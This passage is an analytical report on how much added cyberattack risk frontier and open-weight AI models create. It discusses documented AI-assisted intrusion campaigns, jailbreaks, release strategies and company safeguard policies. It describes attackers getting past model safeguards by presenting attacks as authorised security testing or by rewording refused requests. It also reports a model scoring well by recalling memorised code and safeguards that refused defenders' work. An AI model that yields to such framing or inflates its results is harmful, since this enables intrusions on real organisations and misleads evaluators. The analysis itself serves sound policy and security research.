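Late discovery can make a rise in attacks look like a fall. Suppose attacks double from 1,000 to 2,000 per month after a release, and 30 percent of attacks are discovered within a month. One month later, the analyst knows of only 600 of the 2,000 attacks, fewer than the 1,000 known from an earlier, fully reported month. A fair comparison would use the 300 attacks that were known one month after that earlier month.

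Counts of published vulnerabilities are easy to get but are a poor measure of harm, because they also rise when defenders search harder. When a defender finds and fixes a flaw, the count rises by one, but the fix may prevent an attack.

### Attacks with closed models

In an early case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a criminal it called GTG-2002 used Claude Code to collect passwords, enter networks and extort victims over stolen data. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies.

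In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The group bypassed Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Claude looked for ways in, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Some of the passwords Claude reported did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

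Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with the model, so these cases are good evidence that attackers used AI. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. A state group has trained staff who could have attacked some of the same targets, though perhaps fewer at once.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls, whose owners had left management access open to the internet with weak passwords. Amazon considered the attacker unsophisticated, so AI may have replaced skills the attacker lacked. An estimate based only on exploit-writing scores would have missed this harm.

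In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which is closer to the ability that worried people about Mythos Preview. But the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out later, so any help criminals were already getting from AI in May belongs in the baseline for both models.

### 395 organisations in three days

The best-documented case involving a model with published weights is the campaign against PaperCut, the print-management software. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a network of internet sensors, had watched one of the attacker's servers since early July. It describes the attacker as probably Russian-speaking.

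PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. On the afternoon of 31 August, the attacker set up an empty workspace, compared the old and new versions of the software, and began building exploits with AI. Just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a real organisation for the first time, and by the evening had full control of its network. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents started on the target list and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

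The attacker ran the agents in OpenAI's Codex, a scaffold for coding work, but with a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one. According to GreyNoise, by 2 September the agents had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

| Result | Number | Share of the 440 systems |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut system compromised | 440 | 100% |
| Passwords or other credentials collected | 280 | 64% |
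| Deeper system or network secrets collected | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the organisation's Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The 3 percent in the last row is not a success rate, because the attacker had not followed up on every victim. The row therefore gives less support than it first appears to for the view that getting in is the easy part. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise did not know whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or hand the access to someone else. GreyNoise also helped warn the victims, which may have prevented some of the damage.

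A person still ran the campaign. The attacker chose the product, gave permission to continue when the system asked, and supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid. The agents did not follow the list reliably. According to GreyNoise's country totals, 20 of the 440 systems were in listed countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China.

An ordinary script with a working exploit can attack many machines at once, so the four hours are better evidence of what AI added than the 26 seconds. The four hours also fit the results of Anthropic's tests on published fixes. However, this attacker had run other campaigns before and used many public hacking tools, and criminals had already exploited older PaperCut flaws. Some of these organisations would probably have been attacked anyway, but later.

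It is also unclear how much the published weights mattered. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but an attacker can also pay DeepSeek or a hosting company to run them. If this attacker paid for access, the model's price and weak safeguards may have mattered more than the option to run it privately.

### A hacking tool that works with any model

A free scaffold called ARTEX complicates the attribution further. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the tool's agents turn it into commands. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, and some reached privileged accounts within three hours of choosing a target. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once.

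The known damage includes the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also lists an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes this access as attempted sign-ins. An estimate of harm depends heavily on which description is right. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, attributed breaches at about 140 targets in 11 days to one Chinese group using ARTEX.

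ARTEX has no model of its own, but users can connect Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. In the installations that attackers controlled, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. It says attackers used them because they are capable enough, cost little, and showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing.

These attackers did not seem to need the best open-weight model available. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost almost forty times as much per attempt as DeepSeek V4-Pro. For an attacker who runs thousands of attempts against poorly defended companies, a cheaper model may add more risk than a better one. This evidence is biased, though, because investigators mostly see attackers who expose their own systems, and a careful group that runs GLM-5.3 in private would be much harder to notice.

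Amazon also caught some ARTEX users by accident. CJ Moses, who heads information security at Amazon Web Services, reports that the agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers between 3 October and 5 November. The requests contained the agents' working memory, so the use of AI is documented in these cases. The Vanguard USA adds that in the largest campaign, attackers stole keys to paid AI services and used those services to search for more keys. Criminals who can steal access to hosted models have less need to download a model.

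Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Copies kept circulating, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. That count measures how widely people had installed the tool, including for legitimate testing, not how many attacks they carried out.

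The FBI published its alert on 13 November, during a series of failures at Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic control. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reports that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX, to AI or to any cyberattack. On 16 November, attackers exploited a flaw in the website tool Optimizely and put malicious code on sites associated with at least 178 organisations. Counting the whole series as AI attacks because of the timing would have mixed one real attack with several technical faults.

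### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October, PHP's developers released patches for two critical flaws that researchers named PHP2Shell. About 70 percent of websites use the PHP programming language, and in the worst case, an attacker could take over a server without logging in.

In this case, it is well established that defenders used AI. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* dates the first report to 11 August. The security firm Calif showed PHP's maintainers how to run code on a server through a problem they had noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently found the same cause, and the security company Wiz reported its own findings on 24 August. Calif used OpenAI's models and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik explained that nobody had fixed the problem earlier because no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human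 one".

It is much less clear what the attackers used. Moses reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned about the flaws. Three teams had already used AI to find them or their cause, so an attacker with a good model might have done the same. But many people had known about the flaws since August, and one of those people could have leaked the details. Xataka notes that there is no proof that AI explains the early attempt.

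Moses also argues that AI lets attackers turn a published fix into an exploit within hours or even minutes, as reported in DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. The tests on published fixes make this plausible, but the claim is a general inference, not evidence of how anyone attacked PHP.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and eventually millions. Successful attacks were harder to find. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company Sophos reported one, then withdrew the report because it had seen only scanning and failed attempts. A memory protection called ASLR makes the flaws hard to exploit reliably. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried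 to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that most of the public exploits, many of them written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems.

A researcher later recorded an attacker running code on a decoy server, but the decoy was set up to make this easy. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who warned that confirmed break-ins "usually surface weeks or months later". Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* describes such break-ins, which the security company Dream Research reported later. Attackers had scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable, and used the PHP flaws with another flaw to take over 24 of them and one management server. Dream Research found Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi among the attackers' tools, but could not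 tell what the attackers had done with them.

The number of attempts can therefore be a poor measure of harm even when investigators can count them well. Most of the millions of attempts Cloudflare recorded were probably automated probes that took almost no effort to send, so the total is a poor guide to the number of serious attacks. The harm also went beyond break-ins. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and volunteers had to prepare patches in a hurry. An estimate that counts only stolen data and ransoms would leave out the cost of those shutdowns.

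### The release of GLM-5.3 as an experiment

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, after holding them back for safety testing. Anyone could then run the model without supervision, and it wrote browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. This is about as close as any release has come to the one Anthropic decided against in April.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control changes conditions for some people at a known time, and the researcher compares what happens before and after. The table applies this to the main cases.

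| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Could GLM-5.3's weights explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Developer's own records | No, it came too early |
| Breached firewalls, January and February | Amazon's investigation | No, it came too early |
| PaperCut | Observation of the attacker's systems | No, the agents used a DeepSeek model |
| ARTEX campaigns | Captured agent memory and exposed installations | Perhaps some, but DeepSeek's models dominate |
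| First PHP attempt | None | Unknown |
| 25 servers breached through PHP | AI tools in the attackers' environment | No sign of it |

Dates alone can be misleading. The PaperCut campaign began within days of GLM-5.3's release, and the attackers used a Chinese open-weight model against hundreds of organisations. If GreyNoise had not identified the model, the campaign would have looked like strong evidence that GLM-5.3 had added risk. The PHP flaws became public in October, but Calif had reported them before Z.ai published the weights.

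The release date is also a less precise dividing line than an experiment needs. The ARTEX scaffold appeared only weeks earlier, so a rise in attacks that autumn could come from the scaffold, the new model or both. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced the model entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. A well-funded state could have done similar training in private before the release. Most criminals would start using the model some time after the release, because they first have to hear about it, find somewhere to run it and build it into their tools.

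Analysts could compare attacks that GLM-5.3 should make easier, such as those using recently patched browser flaws, with a comparison group that it should hardly affect, such as phone calls to a help desk. If the browser attacks rose from 100 to 150 a month and the phone attacks from 100 to 130, the release would account for about 20 of the 50 extra browser attacks, provided that both kinds would otherwise have grown equally. That is doubtful, because attackers may switch from one method to the other. Nobody seems to have published monthly counts detailed enough for this comparison.

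### "Would've been fine"

In early October, Nathan Lambert argued from the same release that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He accepted that attacks would have increased, but expected "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". He also wrote that people who feared open-weight models had in effect made a prediction that events could now prove wrong.

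The disclosures that security practitioners called "Black October" came two weeks later. Sundararajan's *Black October* lists the main ones. A researcher reported weak keys that could let criminals impersonate legitimate websites, PHP announced its flaws, attackers compromised a version of the AI software LiteLLM, and GitLab fixed a flaw of the highest severity. Only the LiteLLM compromise was an actual attack. The other three were reported problems, so they are better evidence of faster searching for flaws than of added harm.

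When some critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he answered with quotations. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said on 10 April that if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written on 7 April that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Wiblin's statement is strong enough for events to contradict it, but they can't contradict Anthropic's because it gives no date or measure of severity.

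Current and former AI company staff gave strong warnings in October. Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers* quotes Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that it "feels like March 1, 2020 for Cyber". UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* reports that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, expected a huge wave of vulnerabilities and too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer believed that people could fix all the bugs. These are forecasts about flaws and repairs, so they don't refute Lambert's point that little harm had followed from GLM-5.3.

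On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post, "but I'm nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse. He still thought the chaos had affected only people who run large digital products.

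GLM-5.3 is a weak test of Lambert's claim about April. By the end of August, defenders had had almost five months to use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. GLM-5.3 also had not been shown to match Mythos Preview at long attacks. An open-weight Mythos in April could therefore have done more damage than GLM-5.3 did in the autumn. Lambert also wrote little more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, too soon to expect most espionage cases to be visible.

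The cases do support him on one point. In the attacks that investigators could examine, attackers made considerable progress using weak passwords, flaws that already had published fixes, and a cheap model. If such attackers still had plenty of easy targets, a model that was better at writing exploits would have added less risk in April than the warnings implied. Defenders' head start helped less with open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known fix months later.

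### No effect, a faster trend or a sudden change

We can make Lambert's distinction between an acceleration and a step change exact. Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks a month when a model comes out, already growing by 3 percent a month. The release might change nothing, double the growth rate to 6 percent (an acceleration), or immediately raise attacks by half and leave the growth rate at 3 percent (a step change).

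| Months after the release | No effect | Faster trend | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 1,060 | 1,545 |
| 3 | 1,093 | 1,191 | 1,639 |
| 12 | 1,426 | 2,012 | 2,139 |

If monthly counts vary by about 10 percent by chance, three months of data are enough to detect the sudden change but not to tell a faster trend from no effect. After a year, the faster trend is easy to detect, but it has raised counts almost as much as the sudden change would have, so the analyst also needs the early months to tell the two apart. This assumes that every attack is counted. If only 30 percent of attacks are known and that share varies from month to month, even a 50 percent rise could go unnoticed at first.

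The public record of the first eleven weeks after GLM-5.3's release therefore rules out very little. It is evidence against a sudden, society-wide breakdown, which people would have noticed without statistics, but espionage could have risen considerably, as could ordinary break-ins that victims have yet to discover. Nor is the record enough to tell whether the release sped up the existing trend in attacks or had no effect.

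There is better evidence for total uplift, meaning that AI as a whole has increased attacks. Attackers have repeatedly chosen to use AI, an apparently unskilled one broke into 600 firewalls, and the PaperCut attacker used a fix to develop a working attack in an afternoon. The published cases can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the counts of 17 organisations in 2025 and 395 in 2026 come from different methods, and investigators were also looking harder by 2026.

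Total losses would not settle the question either. NDTV Profit reports that attackers stole a record $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and that the FBI attributes the theft to North Korea. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, that one theft equals about 14 percent of an average month's losses. Lambert points out that hackers have long stolen from such exchanges, so a jump in October's losses would be weak evidence of GLM-5.3's effect unless investigators could show what the thieves used.

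More time will help only partly. By September 2027, the faster trend in the table would be about 40 percent above the line for no effect. But by then developers will probably have released several newer models, and a count of attacks alone could not separate GLM-5.3's contribution from theirs.

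## Choosing between open release, restricted access and delay

Developers have to choose how to release a model long before anyone can use incident records to measure the harm it did. The choice affects risk even when two models are equally capable. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview write browser exploits about equally well, but anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3 in private, while Anthropic decides who may use Mythos Preview.

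### Equal skill, different risk

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

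Some closed models are less strict. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards across many subjects. But the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak for all users at once.

In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, GLM-5.3's safeguards proved weak, while Claude models with their safeguards on withstood the same attempts to bypass them. Attackers may not even need to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, since Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the officially released version, unmodified, refused nothing when Irregular ran it through 13 attack scenarios. Better training would help only a little, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can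 circumvent its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI notes of GLM-5.2.

The ability to withdraw access can be worth more than the safeguards. Suppose attackers with free use of a new model would cause an extra $500 million of harm a month. If someone defeats a closed model's safeguards and the developer takes 12 days to notice and fix the flaw, the failure causes about $200 million of extra harm. If the developer has published the weights, the extra harm continues until an equivalent open-weight model would have appeared anyway. If that takes five months, the total is $2.5 billion. The closed model loses this advantage if the developer never notices the flaw.

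According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. AISI adds that this permanence helps honest users, since no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on.

Saxe thinks monitoring mattered more than refusals. He thinks many attackers avoided using AI agents in earnest because they feared what might later be found in a developer's logs, and that running a model on their own machines removes that fear.

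Model refusals did little to deter at least one attacker. Uren describes a case in which the security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a low-skilled hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. The objections might still have exposed him if they had led someone to review his account, but investigators learned about him from the files he left behind.

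Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish legitimate security work from crime without information about the user's intent. A developer that checks its customers' identities has some of this information, but nobody does when the model runs privately.

Hardware still limits who can run an open model on their own machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. The H200, the chip Saxe has in mind, holds 141 gigabytes, so eight of them can hold the model and leave room for its working memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the space, usually with some loss of quality, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has only 320 billion parameters. A state agency or a successful gang could afford an eight-chip machine. An amateur would more likely rent one or pay a hosting company, which might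 keep its own logs.

If the black market that Saxe expects appears, police could go after the sellers, but past operations suggest that this would disrupt the market for months at most. Uren notes that the malware services Bumblebee, SystemBC and DanaBot each came back within three to six months of a takedown.

Price affects how widely attackers can use a model. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3. An attacker who needs one good exploit would pay 28 times as much per token written for a model that finds it, so a high price mainly deters attackers who rely on high-volume use.

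Safeguards also hinder defenders. Refusals slowed down Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, when it investigated a break-in this summer. Axios reports that the American models it turned to declined to help, so it used GLM-5.2.

### Two kinds of vetting

Anthropic and OpenAI handled similar models very differently in April (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*). Anthropic kept its model within Project Glasswing, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers and relied on safeguards to stop it from providing exploits. Security workers blocked by the safeguards could have them relaxed by proving their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Those who showed they were legitimate defenders could also get specialised versions with stronger hacking skills and fewer restrictions.

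Glasswing delayed attackers by very different amounts of time depending on which rival model one counts. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI thought it might be better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks, though it completed the simulated corporate network slightly less often. An attacker who could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards therefore waited 16 days, while one who needed an open-weight model that writes exploits equally well waited almost five months.

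The users at that time were mostly large organisations with their own engineers, such as Mozilla. Flaws in volunteer-run software mostly stayed in the queue. Uren reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 companies but raised no similar objection to GPT-5.5, a comparable release that anyone could already buy. So for a while the government was holding back the more cautious of the two releases.

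OpenAI's approach reached more defenders because a small hospital or a lone maintainer could apply without an invitation. But attackers could misuse the model by bypassing either the safeguards or the identity check, and nobody has published how often either one fails.

Uren doubted that either kind of staggered access achieves much. Former Google engineer Niels Provos had used older models, some of them open-weight, with his own scaffold to rediscover bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Uren took this to mean that the gap between a novice with a new model and an expert with an old one is smaller than it seems. This is a reason to expect restrictions to do little against experts, though they may still keep novices, who are far more numerous, from using a new model.

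### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the order of 12 June

In June, Anthropic tried selling one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with its hacking skills available. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, had extra safeguards that passed requests touching on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the older Opus 4.8. In principle, this gives ordinary customers the model's other capabilities while reserving the dangerous ones for defenders.

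The safeguards were new, since a week earlier Anthropic had written that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack Fable 5, and that they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

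A thousand hours is a short test for a public product. If testers come across such jailbreaks at random, finding none in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. At the top of that range, 10,000 people who each tried for an hour would find about 30.

Three days after the release, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak in Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the government then placed export controls on both models that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because the rule was too complicated to follow. The outside testers may still have been right, since a jailbreak that works on one kind of request is not universal. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and notes that developers and governments had not agreed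 on one, so the officials who acted on 12 June had no standard way to judge how severe this jailbreak was.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after the order. Axios reported that the model seemed to match Opus 4.8 at working through long tasks on its own. Anyone could then download the Chinese model, including foreigners who had just lost access to Anthropic's best models. By late June, American officials had allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which cites Axios.

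Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the withdrawn models, was much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, so the order deprived any criminal with a working jailbreak of a tool that GLM-5.2 could not replace. But the models began to return after about two weeks, and it is hard to say who made use of the delay. Vetted partners could not use the withdrawn models to search for flaws. Anthropic could use the time to repair the jailbreak, but it might also have done so while the partners kept working.

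Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The suspicion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it is right, public access to closed models helped shorten the lag between closed and open models, and blocking distillation could lengthen it. Anthropic's Fable 5 had one safeguard aimed at rival developers rather than hackers, which downgraded distillation requests. At first it did so without telling the user, but after AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

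### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access in the meantime, and maintainers of open-source projects could ask Z.ai to scan their code. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

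Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to write a patch for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. If a partner with two weeks of early access found a flaw on the first day and reported it at once, the patch would be ready around the time the weights came out. Companies would then take a median of 43 days to install it, so even in this favourable case attackers would have the model before most users had the fix. Z.ai would have had to wait about eight weeks to cover both patching and installation.

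Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash while it was still delaying the release of the larger model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash later combined two known flaws into a Chrome exploit in Anthropic's tests.

Z.ai also promised to reserve its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can enforce that on its own service, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. Its vetting therefore ended in practice on the day of the release. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer those models.

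### Restrict, release, adapt or test

Restricting a model reduces harm if attackers would do more damage with it than the excluded defenders would prevent. Suppose a general release would let attackers do an extra $500 million of damage a month and let those defenders prevent $300 million. Holding the model back for five months then reduces total damage by $1 billion. If the defenders would instead prevent $600 million a month, the same delay increases it by $500 million. Nobody has measured well how much damage the excluded defenders would prevent, and in much of the policy dispute people are guessing at it from different examples.

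Anthropic argues for restricting access because it gives defenders a head start. The Stimson Center's main objection is that if restriction became routine, a few companies and agencies would decide who gets the best tools, and countries that depend on American models would learn that Washington can cut them off. The Center also suspects that officials could use safety rules to discipline companies they dislike, since the restrictions followed a public clash over military use of Claude.

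The article adds that restriction diverts money and attention from repairs. The administration that ordered the export controls also proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's budget for 2027. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but a government can restrict a model without cutting its security agency's budget. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, the first model of its kind. Its position may therefore differ from Anthropic's less on what was right in April than on what would be right in the years after.

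Saxe (2026) argues for wide release in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before anyone else sees it. He thinks they also have more to gain, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without AI. He wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse, since attackers will avoid monitored services.

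Saxe supports American open-weight models, though he accepts that they would give attackers more capability to use unobserved. He worries more about a world in which most AI in democracies runs on models under China's indirect control, with permission to execute commands on everyone's servers. Here he is weighing the marginal risk of an American release against a different kind of danger, so someone could accept his argument about closed models and reject this one.

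Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) makes a broader case for openness. It divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and spreading the patch. An open project can share this work among many people instead of leaving it all to a single company, as a closed project does. A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model inside its own network without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but the investigation in which closed models would not help has since provided a good example for its argument.

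Part of that argument is about open software rather than open models, since volunteers can share the work of fixing Linux just as well with a closed model if its developer lets them use it. The argument for open weights in particular rests on privacy, control and not being subject to the provider's refusals. Vetted access could remove some of those refusals, but users would still have to send their data to the provider.

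Papadatos answers that attackers adapt faster. He says that a ransomware crew, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. This is a serious problem for Saxe's position, because more computing power does not help defenders who cannot find anyone to install a patch. Saxe would reply that attackers have been slow too. They have had AI that writes convincing lies for several years and have not transformed their business with it. But he wrote that on 1 July, before the PaperCut campaign, in which one attacker went from a published fix to a working attack in an afternoon. Monitoring also does not deter every attacker, since the hacker with 14 victims used two monitored closed models.

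Uren, in Lawfare, thinks open-weight models have made the choice of how to release a model irrelevant. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. He reads the warning as an admission that restriction has failed. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He wants them to put their effort into security instead of guardrails and export bans.

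The attacks that investigators have examined support his view of ordinary hacking. But his evidence in June came from tasks that open-weight models already did well. The evaluation he cites found that Kimi 2.5 competed with closed models on structured exercises but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. Restricting Mythos 5 can therefore still withhold some capability from attackers, although restricting April's model no longer would, and the same debate will recur with each new closed model that is clearly ahead.

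In May, Uren recommended that, before regulating, the government count the zero-days that each new model finds, check whether software makers are patching them, and track what older models can do. This would provide much of the information that estimates of marginal risk lack, but the government would have to accept any harm that occurs in the meantime.

Anthropic favours testing sufficiently capable models before release. The executive order of 2 June moved towards this by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Testing a model does not commit anyone in advance to restricting it, and a developer could use the results to show that its model adds little beyond the best open-weight one.

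The American scheme has limited reach. It is voluntary, and The Next Web reports that it covers certain closed models and apparently no open-weight ones so far. Testing before release would be most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. Chinese developers have no obligation to take part. Z.ai chose to test GLM-5.3 before publishing it, but it decided for itself how long the test would last, and it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

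Test results can also mislead. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80 percent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. A tester who looked only at the score would have overestimated how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. Test results can settle whether to release a model only if someone has decided beforehand which result would stop the release.

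### When a rival releases first

Several companies have written rules for what to do if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to reduce its own safeguards in that case. OpenAI first had to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

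Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

The other two companies were less explicit about relaxing anything. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if others adopt them too. Meta's 2025 framework treated a model as a critical risk if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what others offered would not qualify. Some of these documents have since changed.

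The argument for such rules rests on marginal risk. Suppose a company's safeguards prevent $200 million of harm a month when attackers have no good substitute, but cost $50 million a month because the model also refuses defenders' requests. If a rival then publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, most blocked attackers switch to it, and the company's safeguards prevent perhaps $20 million of harm a month, less than they cost. Keeping them would mainly inconvenience people like the investigators at Hugging Face.

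The danger is that companies use each other as an excuse to lower their standards. If two companies take turns setting their standards 10 percent below the other's, after ten steps the standard is at 35 percent of where it began, although neither ever made a large cut. OpenAI's condition prevents this, because two companies that must each stay stricter than the other cannot pull each other down. It does not prevent them from lowering their standards towards those of a third company that has none. Under that condition alone, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 would have allowed OpenAI to relax its standards a long way, so most of the protection has to come from the other condition, on overall risk.

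OpenAI would make that judgement itself, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The centre that drew up the asbestos comparison doubted that companies know enough about their rivals to judge this. That doubt is less justified than it was in 2025, because outside groups such as SaferAI, Far.ai and CAISI now publish tests of several companies' safeguards. A company could be required to cite these tests before it relaxes its own safeguards.

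A narrower rule would also do less damage. A company could relax its safeguards only for tasks that GLM-5.3 does well, since that model has made refusing to help with them largely pointless. It could keep its safeguards for tasks that GLM-5.3 does less well, because the model was still more than 20 points behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. This requires classifiers that can tell the two kinds of task apart, and current classifiers already have trouble telling a defender from an attacker.

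### Harm before release

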